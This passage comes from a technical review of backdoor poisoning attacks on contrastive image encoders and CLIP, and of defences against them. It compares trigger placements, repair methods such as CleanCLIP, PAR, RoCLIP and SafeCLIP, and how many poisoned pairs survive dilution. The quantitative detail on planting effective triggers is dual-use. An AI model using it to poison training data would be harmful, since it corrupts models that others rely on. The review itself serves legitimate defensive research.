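Two later attacks rely on almost the opposite arrangement. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) attributes the backdoor to pairs of crops in which one shows the trigger and the other shows part of an object from the target class. Training maximises the similarity of the two crops, which pulls the trigger's representation towards the object's. Random cropping produces these pairs, and the attack becomes more effective as they become more likely.

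Chen and colleagues built their attack, Noisy Alignment, on the same idea. In an appendix, they describe the "sweet spot" as one view containing the trigger and the other containing only the target object. If each view contains parts of both, they call the result an "information leak", because the encoder can match the views by other shared content without learning to link the trigger to the target. Li and colleagues' derivation, by contrast, requires the trigger in both views, because otherwise training doesn't push the encoder to represent it.

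Some papers treat attacks that need the trigger in every view and attacks that need it missing from one view as the same mechanism. For example, *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* lists CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment among the attacks that exploit triggers persisting across several views, although both work best when the trigger is missing from one view.

What else appears in the crop with the trigger helps explain why the results differ. In the control of Saha and colleagues, that crop usually still shows the Rottweiler, so the encoder can match the two views by the dog and ignore the patch. In Noisy Alignment, one crop shows the trigger on an unrelated picture, such as a panda, and the other shows the target, such as a Rottweiler. The two pictures have little in common, and only the trigger reliably predicts a Rottweiler in the other crop. Representing the trigger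 therefore helps the encoder match the two views, even though the trigger never appears in both.

Chen and colleagues controlled training and gave the encoder positive pairs, each made of an unrelated picture carrying the trigger and a clean picture of the target. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the backdoor succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. In the control of Saha and colleagues, which also put the trigger in one view only, the encoder assigned about 1 per cent of triggered images to the target class. The two experiments differ in other ways, and the direct pairing probably gave the encoder many more poisoned pairs per pass. Still, the size of the gap strongly suggests that a trigger in one view can be enough, provided the target is not in that view as well.

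### What happens to the rest of the picture

Chen and colleagues give another reason for putting the trigger on unrelated pictures. Let $u$ be the embedding of a target-class image, scaled to length one, and let $v$ be the embedding of a marked image. They split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

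The number $\alpha = v\cdot u$ measures how far the marked image points towards the target. The remainder $v_\perp$ holds everything else, including the image's actual content.

Suppose a marked lorry has a component of $\alpha = 0.6$ in the direction of cats and a remainder of length 0.8, which has a component of 0.7 towards lorries. A simple classifier that compares the two scores still labels it a lorry, since its similarity to cats is only 0.6. If training halves the remainder and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the lorry score falls to 0.35 and the label becomes "cat". After rescaling to unit length, the similarity to cats is 0.83, the same as if $\alpha$ had doubled and the remainder had stayed at 0.8.

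In the ordinary patch attack, all the marked pictures show the target class, so no training example would shrink the lorry's contribution. That is why the chain of equalities above left open whether a marked lorry belongs with the patch or with other lorries. Noisy Alignment adds marked pictures of other things and training pulls them towards the target, so the encoder learns to ignore their content when the trigger is present.

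The split adds less mathematically than it seems to, because once $v$ also has length one, $\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2 = 1$, and the paper's two objectives, raising $\alpha$ and shrinking $v_\perp$, imply each other. The substantive difference from the patch attack is in the training images. Chen and colleagues also found that the embeddings of marked images collapse in the directions at right angles to the target. Any very successful backdoor would produce this collapse, so the finding does not show that the collapse caused the success.

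### How well it works

The comparison below comes from the re-test by Chen and colleagues, with about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100. "Direct pairing" is the experiment in which they controlled training. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

| Method | Patch attack | CorruptEncoder | Noisy Alignment | Direct pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 84.8 | 97.3 |
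| BYOL | 70.2 | 20.4 | 71.4 | 98.5 |
| SimSiam | 51.2 | 26.1 | 97.1 | 96.1 |
| SimCLR | 33.9 | 42.1 | 64.8 | 97.7 |

Noisy Alignment beat the patch attack with every method, though only barely with BYOL. CorruptEncoder did better than the patch attack in two cases and much worse in the other two, so separating the trigger from the target does not always help on its own. This fits the argument that the content of the marked picture must also be removed, but the attacks differ in too many ways to establish that cause from the table.

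On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded 73 to 86 per cent of the time and the patch attack 40 to 69 per cent. Both used about 2,500 poisoned images, which is 5 per cent of the dataset, although the paper gives 0.5 per cent. Noisy Alignment outperformed direct pairing with three of the four methods, so direct pairing is not the upper limit that Chen and colleagues take it to be.

CorruptEncoder's low score with BYOL may depend on when it was measured. The attack's score reached 60 to 80 per cent within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data and often fell afterwards. Chen and colleagues suspect that later training spreads the embeddings out and weakens the link between trigger and target, much as Sun and colleagues argue. This explanation is at best incomplete, because BYOL has no negative pairs to push images apart, yet it ended up with the weakest backdoor of the four.

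CLIP does not compare two crops, so Noisy Alignment should lose its advantage there if that advantage depends on what the two crops show. When Chen and colleagues added the same poisoned images to CLIP's training data, the advantage did disappear. The patch attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time and Noisy Alignment 91.3 per cent. The patch attack's high success rate also suggests that an attacker has little need for marked pictures of unrelated objects when the training data includes captions.

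### Training without random crops

If Noisy Alignment works by separating the trigger and the target into different crops, it should fail when both crops show nearly the whole picture. Chen and colleagues tested this as a possible defence:

| Cropping during training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 66.1 | 82.3 |
| Crops of at least 0.8 of the image | 42.9 | 0.5 |
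| No random cropping | 36.1 | 0.9 |

The backdoor vanished, but the encoder also lost much of its accuracy. This makes the result harder to interpret, because an attack can fail on a weak encoder for reasons unrelated to cropping. In the study by Tejankar and colleagues, a BYOL encoder partway through training, with 43 per cent accuracy, had not yet learned a backdoor for ambulances.

The experiment cannot decide between the two explanations, because both predict that the attack will fail without random crops. The derivation by Li and colleagues needs both views to contain the trigger and the target object, and uncropped views do. But once we scale its embeddings to length one, the trigger moves towards the cat only if two views of the cat differ, because otherwise the views match well without the trigger. Uncropped views differ only in details such as colour, so this derivation also predicts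 failure.

### Two routes, and how to tell which one a patch takes

The evidence favours two routes to a backdoor rather than one. In the first, the trigger enters the embedding because both views share it, and it becomes tied to the target because the target is there too. In the second, the trigger enters because it predicts a target object that only the other view shows. Direct pairing shows that the second route works without the first. No experiment has yet shown that the first works without the second for patches. CTRL comes close because its pattern covers the whole image, so almost every crop of a marked picture contains both the pattern and some of the target.

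It is still unclear which pairs of crops make the ordinary patch attack work, because random crops of a marked Rottweiler image produce every combination. Some pairs show the patch in both crops, while others show the patch in one and mostly dog in the other. The first kind might keep the patch in the embedding while the second ties it to Rottweilers. When Saha and colleagues removed the pairs with two patches, the attack collapsed, but nobody has reported removing the pairs with only one.

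A researcher could do that by cropping each poisoned target image before adding the trigger to both crops, and cropping all other images as usual. If the false positives stay near 461 or rise, sharing the trigger is enough, and pairs with the trigger in only one crop did not help the attack and may have weakened it. If they fall towards 23, the patch attack also needs crops that separate the trigger from the dog, and Li and colleagues' derivation leaves out an essential step.

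## 2022 to 2026: what happens when the training objective is changed

Besides changing which crops show the trigger, researchers can look for the cause of a backdoor by changing the loss. If the objective links the trigger to the target class, a different objective should produce a weaker link or undo an existing one. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to protect or repair CLIP rather than explain its weakness, and these often changed the training data along with the loss.

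### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

*CleanCLIP* proposes a way to repair a model that already has a backdoor. The researchers trained CLIP on 3 million image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned with "banana" as the target, and then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs from the same collection. They compared three fine-tuning losses. The first was the ordinary CLIP loss. The second ignored the pairing of images and captions, and applied InfoNCE to each image and an altered copy of it, and separately to each caption and a copy with some words replaced, swapped or deleted. The third, the CleanCLIP method, was the sum of the first two, with equal weights by default.

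The table shows the attack success rate as a percentage. In the last row, the attacker put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas.

| Attack | Before repair | CLIP loss alone | Copies alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| Noise blended over the image | 99.5 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 98.0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Patch, true captions | 83.6 | 70.1 | 0.9 | 11.1 |

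The model kept its ImageNet accuracy of 18 to 19 per cent with both terms, but accuracy fell to between 11 and 13 per cent with the copies alone.

The 100,000 clean pairs contain no triggers, so detecting a trigger does not help the encoder match an image with its altered copy. SimCLR acquires a backdoor through the same kind of matching when its training data is poisoned, because an image and its copy can then share a trigger.

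But the same is true of the CLIP loss, which left the backdoor almost intact. This is probably because a poisoned model already does well on clean pairs, so the CLIP loss hardly changes its weights. The model has not been trained to match copies, so learning to do so has to change the weights. The CLIP loss keeps clean images close to their captions while this happens, but nothing keeps triggered images close to "banana". Without the CLIP loss, clean images also move away from their captions, which would explain the lost accuracy.

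Measurements of the embeddings fit this explanation. In the model poisoned with blended noise, an image and its triggered copy had an average cosine similarity of about 0.19 (converted from the distances in the paper). The repair raised it to 0.72, compared with 0.80 in a model trained without poisoned data.

Supervised fine-tuning can also get this result, without matching copies. *CleanCLIP* reports fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs with an ordinary supervised loss, at ten times the learning rate. No attack then succeeded more than 0.2 per cent of the time. The repair therefore doesn't require a loss that treats images and text separately, although *CleanCLIP* attributes its success to such a loss.

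### Stripes, triangles and a watermark

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, tested whether the repair depends on the trigger. They poisoned OpenAI's finished CLIP by fine-tuning it on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. Besides the usual random noise, they used more regular patterns: coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles, and the word "Watermarked" in red. They then repaired each model with 250,000 clean pairs, using either CleanCLIP or their own method, PAR. These are the attack success rates for a ResNet-50, in per cent:

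| Trigger | Before repair | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Patch of stripes | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Noise over the image | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Stripes over the image | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| Triangles over the image | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| Text over the image | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 |

Both repairs reduced accuracy from about 57 to 53 per cent. CleanCLIP worked much better against noise than against regular patterns. Singh and colleagues think this is because its augmentations include something like noise. That is doubtful, since AutoAugment, the augmentation program CleanCLIP uses, mostly shears and rotates images and changes their colour and contrast.

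A further experiment supports the general idea better. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations cut the success rate of the striped trigger that covers the whole image from 61.8 to 0.1 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. The text trigger's success rate fell only from 42.4 to 34.6 per cent. This matches the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which predicts that the encoder learns to ignore a trigger once it is one of the augmentations. Here the invariance that can help an attacker removes the backdoor, but the defender has to know what the trigger looks like.

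Singh and colleagues also argue that CleanCLIP's extra loss does not itself clean the model. For the striped patch, raising the weight of that loss to as much as 1,000 left the attack's success rate roughly constant. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 reduced the success rate from 89.1 to 16.8 per cent, but also reduced accuracy from 55.5 to 49.8 per cent. They infer that CleanCLIP works only by "destroying the original model".

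That claim is too strong, because their own experiment with added stripes removed a backdoor without such damage. In *CleanCLIP*, raising the weight on the extra loss steadily reduced the success rate of the blended-noise attack and barely changed accuracy. The repair seems to work in two ways. It can train the encoder to ignore changes that resemble the trigger, and it can move the weights so far that the link between trigger and target weakens.

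PAR relies on the second. It rewards the model for moving away from its poisoned state, while the CLIP loss on clean pairs preserves its ordinary abilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{image}}\,[S_{\text{image}}\le\tau] + S_{\text{text}}\,[S_{\text{text}}\le\tau]\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{image}}$ is the average squared distance between the new and old embeddings of the same clean images, and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the same for captions. Each square bracket is 1 while its distance is at most $\tau$ and 0 above that, so training stops pushing the new embeddings away from the old ones once the distance exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau = 2.15$, the new embeddings end up at slightly more than 90° to the old ones.

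The model can still classify images after such a move because CLIP uses only the positions of images and captions relative to each other. If both encoders rotated all their embeddings in the same way, every similarity would stay the same. The rotation would also preserve the backdoor, so the loss does not guarantee a repair. Training with this loss usually does repair the model, which suggests that training more easily changes the model in ways that disturb the trigger's position.

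PAR adds noise to some images and cuts small patches out of others, but it never matches an image with an altered copy. These alterations may partly explain why it did so well against noise triggers. The striped patch remained the hardest trigger to remove. On a vision transformer, it still succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time after PAR and 86.8 per cent after CleanCLIP.

### When the model was trained with both losses

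If repair works by training the model on a new task, it should be less effective when the model has already been trained on that task. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained with the CLIP loss alone to models trained with the CLIP loss and a second loss that matches images and captions with their altered copies. Several successors of CLIP, such as SLIP, add a loss of this type because it improves accuracy.

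They poisoned 0.05 per cent of the pairs with a patch at a random position and false captions about bananas. Every model trained from scratch on this poison started with a success rate above 99 per cent. They then applied CleanCLIP with many different learning rates, and among the models with a success rate of 5 per cent or less, they chose the most accurate. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent:

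| Training pairs | CLIP loss alone, before and after repair | Both losses, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 16.0, 16.5 | 17.0, 14.2 |
| 6 million | 23.8, 24.0 | 23.9, 13.1 |

Removing the backdoor did not reduce accuracy after training with the CLIP loss alone, but it reduced accuracy by nearly half after training with both losses on 6 million pairs.

The pattern held in other settings, although repair sometimes reduced accuracy even with the CLIP loss alone. When Verma and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP, repair removed 17 per cent of the original accuracy with the CLIP loss and 33 per cent with both losses. With vision transformers, it removed 30 and 41 per cent.

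Repair was also harder to control after training with both losses. The best model often appeared partway through fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning could reduce accuracy and strengthen the backdoor again. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure its success rate, so they can't tell when to stop.

When five of the 100,000 cleaning pairs were poisoned, models trained with the CLIP loss alone kept their accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time. For the model trained with both losses on 6 million pairs, the success rate fell below 5 per cent only when the model lost about 80 per cent of its accuracy. For the one trained with both losses on 3 million pairs, no setting brought the success rate below 90 per cent.

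Verma and colleagues tested whether the repair fails simply because it uses the same losses as the original training. They added a task in which the encoder had to predict which of 1,000 groups each image belonged to, but this did not remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. Shrinking the weights and adding noise to them before fine-tuning did not either. Using twice as much clean data and five times as many passes helped slightly. A lack of new training signal is therefore probably not the whole reason the repair fails.

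They conclude that training with both losses implants the backdoor more strongly, but do not explain how. Their poisoned images show many different things, so only the captions can teach the encoder to associate the patch with "banana". Matching copies of each image may teach it to recognise the patch through crops and colour changes, since the patch appears in the image and usually in its copy too. If so, the augmentations used in the repair would have little effect on that recognition. In the terms of Li and colleagues' derivation, the trigger term would keep the pattern in the embedding, while the captions would link it to "banana".

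Under this explanation, augmentation invariance would play a limited role. The experiment does not isolate that role, because the second loss also matched captions with altered captions, and the models trained with both losses used batches half as large. Verma and colleagues advise developers to train with the CLIP loss alone if they may need to remove backdoors later.

### Breaking the pairs during training

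Other defences try to stop the backdoor from forming. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of captions about 2 per cent as large as the dataset. In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP matches each image with the caption in the pool that is most similar to the image, instead of the image's own caption. A picture of a lorry with a false caption about bananas should then usually be matched with a caption about lorries. In the other passes, RoCLIP uses the ordinary CLIP loss. It augments images and captions in every pass.

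Yang and colleagues trained on 1 million image-caption pairs, including 150 with a patch in the upper left corner of the image and a false caption. RoCLIP reduced the backdoor attack's success rate from 78 to 0 per cent. Targeted poisoning succeeded on 2 of 16 images, down from 15. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6 to 6.6 per cent, although Yang and colleagues describe RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy as on par with CLIP's. Linear-probe accuracy rose on nine of ten datasets.

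A smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs separated the pool from the augmentations:

| Training | Backdoor success (%) | Linear probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.3 | 62.1 |
| Pool only | 0.67 | 60.1 |
| Augmentation only | 0.33 | 72.9 |
| Both | 0 | 67.1 |

Augmentation alone almost eliminated the backdoor and gave the highest accuracy. If the test used 300 images, as the main one did, 0.33 per cent is a single image. This result is relevant to why a corner patch works on CLIP but fails on image-only methods. Yang and colleagues used random crops, flips, colour changes and blur much like SimCLR's, without comparing two views, and the corner patch almost never worked. Strong augmentation can therefore defeat the patch even when the encoder isn't trained to ignore it by comparing views. However, they also altered the captions, so cropping may not be the only cause.

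RoCLIP also cut the success rate of an attack with true captions from 97.3 to 0 per cent, probably because of the augmentations. The pool should offer little protection against this attack, because the most similar caption for a marked image of a banana would normally be another caption about bananas.

RoCLIP did less well against a patch at random positions. When Singh and colleagues adapted it to fine-tune OpenAI's CLIP on poisoned data, attacks using a noise patch still succeeded 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with only 1.5 per cent for noise over the whole image. They used about 33 times the poisoning rate of the original test and did not train from scratch, so the result may understate how well RoCLIP works.

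The same team's second defence, SafeCLIP, goes further by keeping suspicious pairs away from the CLIP loss. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry* (not to be confused with the paper of the same name by Tao and colleagues), give the procedure:

1. Train the image and text encoders separately for five passes, so that similar images group together and so do similar captions.
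2. Apply the CLIP loss once to all pairs, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This connects the large groups, such as pictures of cats and captions about cats, but hardly connects a lorry with a false caption about bananas.
3. Measure the similarity of each image to its caption, and split the pairs into a "safe" set with high similarity and a "risky" set.
4. Train on the safe set with the CLIP loss, and on the images and captions of the risky set separately. Move more pairs into the safe set as training continues.

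In the first step, the triggered images could form their own group because they share a patch. SafeCLIP therefore matches each image with a similar image from a pool instead of with its own altered copy, which makes the patch less useful for finding the match.

SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from as much as 100 per cent to 0, and that of targeted poisoning from 93.75 per cent to 0. The poisoned share of its safe set could be as low as 0.000375 per cent, or about four pairs in a million. The SafeCLIP paper assumes that a backdoor attacker can poison at most 0.15 per cent of the dataset, so its guarantees may not hold under heavier poisoning.

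SafeCLIP uses image-only contrastive learning as protection, even though attackers can backdoor image-only encoders. These facts are compatible because the attack it mainly guards against spreads the trigger over images of many classes, so the attacker's target class cannot be identified from the images alone. The decoupling defence of Huang and colleagues relies on the same property. By this reasoning, SafeCLIP offers little protection against banana images that carry the trigger and have true captions, since they should look like safe pairs.

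### A student that never sees the trigger

For image-only encoders, Saha and colleagues tried distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate an existing one, the teacher. They took MoCo v2 encoders with 1 per cent poison in their training data and trained students on clean, unlabelled images. For each image, the teacher's embedding gives a set of similarities to other images, and the student learns to reproduce this set. The numbers of false positives are out of 5,000 triggered images:

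| Encoder | Accuracy on clean images (%) | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned teacher | 50.1 | 1,683 |
| Student, 25% of the dataset | 44.6 | 38 |
| Student, 10% | 38.3 | 45 |
| Student, 5% | 32.1 | 54 |

Training a student to copy the teacher's embeddings of clean images removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, and by much more when clean images were scarce. All three students produced close to the 50 or so false positives expected by chance. The clean-image embeddings evidently do not carry the backdoor, which depends on the teacher's response to the trigger, and that response is not part of the student's training data.

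Distillation provides little evidence about whether matching views caused that response, because it replaces the poisoned data as well as the loss. Saha and colleagues also suggest going back to Jigsaw or RotNet, which change the objective but keep the poisoned data. However, those encoders are too weak for a clear comparison.

### The same poison with another loss

To find out what the loss contributes, researchers need to leave the poison in the data and change only the loss. *CleanCLIP* includes such a comparison. The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on the same poisoned data with and without the matching of altered copies, and measured how often each attack succeeded, in per cent:

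| Attack | CLIP loss alone | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9 | 90.7 |
| Noise blended over the image | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 88.4 |
| Patch, true captions | 83.6 | 0.01 |

If augmentation invariance made CLIP easier to backdoor, the numbers on the right should be higher. In the first three rows, they had almost no room to rise, and the false captions alone can link the trigger to the target. The last row is a better test. All the marked images have captions about bananas, much as all of Saha and colleagues' marked images showed the target class, so training the encoder to match augmented copies of an image should have strengthened the link between the patch and bananas. But the backdoor disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

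Other studies disagree with this result. Verma and colleagues also trained a model with both losses on marked images with true captions. The model lost 16 per cent of its accuracy when they removed the backdoor, so the attack must have worked in their case. For poisoned data more generally, the SafeCLIP paper reports that adding separate image and text losses can increase the attack's success rate, because these losses group the triggered images together, which makes it easier for the CLIP loss to connect them with the false captions.

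A backdoor in CLIP does not require augmentation invariance, and it is unclear whether invariance makes one easier to plant. There is stronger evidence that invariance makes a backdoor harder to remove, but that evidence comes from one group and from a loss that also changed how the model learned text. None of these defences shows what happens to an image-only encoder that stops matching views but keeps its accuracy. The best evidence on that question is still the comparison between MoCo v3 and the masked autoencoder.

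## 2021 to 2026: does more training data dilute the poison?

In these repair experiments, researchers trained most of the models they poisoned from scratch on one to six million image-caption pairs, whereas OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million. Whether the results hold at CLIP's scale depends on whether an attack needs a certain fraction of poisoned data or a certain number of poisoned examples.

### Fifty thousand pairs to three million

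Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and shrank the clean data, because training repeatedly on more than 3 million pairs would have taken too much compute. They put the patch in a fixed corner and measured the backdoor z-score, which shows how similar the trigger makes unrelated images. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score was about the same at every dataset size from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, it was just as high for datasets of up to about a million pairs, but lower at 2 and 3 million. They suggest that above some threshold number of poisoned pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

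The result with 300 pairs rules out a simple proportional rule, because the poisoning rate fell sixtyfold, from 0.6 to 0.01 per cent, with almost no effect. But the number of pairs isn't all that matters, because 75 pairs worked among a million and weakened among 2 million. A minimum rate of about 0.005 per cent would fit all the results, since the rate with 75 pairs fell from 0.0075 to 0.004 per cent between those two sizes, and the rate with 300 pairs never fell below 0.01 per cent. With such a minimum, 300 pairs would start to fail at around 6 million, twice the largest size in this test.

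The same study also tests a larger dataset, but only for targeted poisoning. Fifteen poisoned pairs among 15 million from YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, succeeded 20 per cent of the time. On Conceptual Captions, three poisoned pairs among 3 million had succeeded 40 per cent of the time. The attack did worse on YFCC despite the same poisoning rate and five times as many poisoned pairs, but Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison. If both figures come from 32 models, the gap could be chance. The captions in the two collections also differ, so dataset size may not be the cause.

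### One poisoned pair in ten batches

Some simple arithmetic shows why a fixed number of poisoned pairs might survive dilution. Let $n$ be the number of training pairs, $m$ the number of poisoned ones, $B$ the batch size and $E$ the number of passes through the data. On average,

$$\text{poisoned pairs per batch} = \frac{Bm}{n}, \qquad \text{poisoned pairs seen over the whole training} = Em$$

Only the first quantity depends on the size of the dataset. The table uses Carlini and Terzis's settings, with batches of 1,024 and 30 passes, and then adds ten times as much data:

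| | 3 million pairs | 30 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 300 | 300 |
| Poisoning rate (%) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Batches per pass | 2,930 | 29,300 |
| Average number of batches per poisoned pair | 10 | 98 |
| Other pairs in the batch with a poisoned pair | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Times the model sees each poisoned pair | 30 | 30 |
| Times it sees any poisoned pair | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Each poisoned pair has much the same effect on training in both columns. The loss compares it with 1,023 other pairs, which are nearly always clean, so the patch is enough to pick out the right caption. The columns differ in how much clean training happens between one poisoned pair and the next, during which the model could forget the trigger.

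Training on clean data seems to remove a fully learned backdoor from a CLIP model very slowly. In *CleanCLIP*, fine-tuning on clean pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss left the patch backdoor almost intact, though the learning rate was fifty times lower than in the original training. A partly learned backdoor may fade faster, which could be why 75 poisoned pairs stopped working in the larger datasets.

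The arithmetic also depends on the developer making the same number of passes whatever the size of the dataset. A developer with enough computing power to process only 90 million pairs in total would make 30 passes over 3 million pairs but only 3 over 30 million. The model would then train on poisoned pairs 900 times instead of 9,000. With a fixed computing budget, the poisoning rate therefore determines how often the model trains on the poison. OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 passes over all 400 million pairs, so it did not save computing in this way.

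### Seventy-five pairs can be enough

The *CleanCLIP* researchers varied both the poison count and the size of the dataset, and measured the attack success rate directly. They trained each model from scratch and then repaired it by fine-tuning on clean pairs with both losses:

| Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Poisoning rate (%) | Attack success before repair (%) | Attack success after repair (%) |
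|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025 | 95.3 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01 | 98.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05 | 99.9 | 7.7 |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1 | 98.9 | 10.9 |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3 | 99.7 | 24.7 |

The first row shows that 0.005 per cent is not a general minimum. Carlini and Terzis had found only a weak effect with the same number of poisoned pairs, 75 among 3 million. *CleanCLIP* trained its models for 64 passes instead of 30, so they processed poisoned pairs 4,800 times instead of 2,250. Its batches held 128 pairs, which gave each poisoned pair eight times as much weight in a batch as in Carlini and Terzis's training. Its poisoned captions also used wording similar to the zero-shot classifier's. Any of these differences could explain the higher success rate, so the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the training recipe as well as the dataset.

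The bottom three rows test dilution with a fixed number of poisoned pairs, and the success rate before repair hardly changes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1,500 poisoned pairs are twenty times as many as the attack needed among 3 million. A stricter test would start with 75 poisoned pairs and add clean data until the attack failed.

After repair, the success rate rises steadily with the poisoning rate. Diluting the poison may therefore make a backdoor easier to remove even when it doesn't prevent one. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about how heavily the repair weighted the matching of altered copies. With a heavier weight, the last figure fell from 24.7 to 14 per cent.

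### What the tests on 400 million pairs measured

*CleanCLIP* also describes an attack on OpenAI's model, which had been trained on 400 million pairs. The researchers fine-tuned it on another 500,000 pairs, including 1,500 poisoned ones, for five passes. The backdoor succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 59.6 to 58.4 per cent.

The experiment shows that extensive earlier training on clean data does not protect a model from poison in later fine-tuning, which matters to anyone who downloads a CLIP model that a stranger has fine-tuned. It does not show that a backdoor survives heavy dilution. The 1,500 poisoned pairs make up less than 0.0004 per cent of all the model's training data, but they all came at the end, where they made up 0.3 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and no clean training followed.

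Among these studies, the largest dataset used to train a poisoned CLIP from scratch is the 15 million YFCC pairs, and that test involved no trigger. Huang and colleagues used the largest dataset for backdoors, CC12M, which has about 12 million pairs. They ran eight attacks on it, mainly to test whether they could detect the poisoned samples. OpenAI's dataset is more than 25 times larger than either.

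### Triggers in the text

A more recent test of scale puts triggers in captions instead of images. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions or YFCC. They paired pictures of boats with captions about other things, and added a rare word or a fixed sentence to each of these captions as the trigger. A search containing the trigger should then return pictures of boats. With the fixed sentence, a boat came first in 98.7 per cent of searches on the Conceptual Captions model and 79.1 per cent on the YFCC model.

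The attacks needed few poisoned pairs, but the number depended on the dataset. On Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 pairs were enough to put a boat among the first five results more than 80 per cent of the time. On YFCC, the rare word needed 75 pairs and the sentence 250. The two datasets were the same size, so neither the number nor the proportion of poisoned pairs alone can explain the difference. Yao and colleagues attribute it to YFCC's noisier captions, which make any association harder to learn, including a false one. This could also explain why targeted poisoning did worse on YFCC.

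They also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poisoning rate constant. The attacks' success rose quickly as the dataset grew and then levelled off, and they take this as evidence that the poison count matters. The result does count against a rule based purely on the poisoning rate, which predicts no change. But a model trained on more data also trains for more steps and gets better at matching images with text. That could itself raise the attacks' success, because a model that can barely find pictures of boats can't reliably return them for a trigger. The test also doesn't measure dilution, because the poison grew along with the clean data.

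### Image-only attacks fade sooner

Attacks on encoders trained only on images weaken much faster as the poison decreases. When Saha and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the average number of false positives among 5,000 triggered images fell from 1,683 at 1 per cent to 461 at 0.5 per cent. At 0.05 per cent, or about 65 marked images, it was almost the same as for an encoder with no poison.

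CTRL shows a similar decline. Li and colleagues report that raising the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR increased the success rate by "61.2%". This must mean percentage points, because a relative increase would imply a higher success rate at 0.1 per cent poisoning than they found at 0.5. The attack therefore succeeded about 24 per cent of the time with 50 marked images, compared with 85 per cent with 500 and 10 per cent by chance.

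By the earlier estimate for MoCo v2, a rarer trigger is a more effective shortcut on each image that carries it. Detecting the trigger lowers the loss on a marked image by about 5.3 when 0.5 per cent of images carry it. At 0.05 per cent, the reduction is about 7.6, because fewer other images share the trigger. But marked images then appear in training only a tenth as often, and the encoder has to learn the link to the target class without a caption.

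Captions seem to make each poisoned sample far more effective. In the 2023 follow-up to CTRL, encoders were trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, so they processed the 500 marked images 250,000 times in total. Carlini and Terzis's models processed poisoned image-caption pairs only 9,000 times.

We can't tell from these experiments whether the number of poisoned images or the poisoning rate matters, because each experiment used a dataset of fixed size, so lowering one lowers the other. The share of the target class that carries the trigger also falls. At a poisoning rate of 0.05 per cent on ImageNet-100, about 95 per cent of the target images are clean, so the encoder has many examples of the class without the trigger.

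The closest thing to a dilution test is Saha and colleagues' run on the full ImageNet, which has ten times as many images as ImageNet-100. With every image of the target class marked, the attack succeeded about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent on ImageNet-100. The drop may not be due to dilution alone, because the full dataset also has ten times as many classes, and many triggered images were classified as other dog breeds instead of Rottweilers.

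Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred marked images might still be enough to backdoor a model trained on a much larger dataset, but they did not test this. Their largest training set has 1.3 million images, whereas SEER, a self-supervised model they mention, was trained on a billion.

### Why a rate doesn't carry over

Researchers usually report poisoning rates, which mean very different things in datasets of different sizes:

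| Dataset | Training samples | 300 poisoned samples as a rate (%) | Number of samples at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.6 | 25 |
| ImageNet-100 | 127,000 | 0.24 | 63 |
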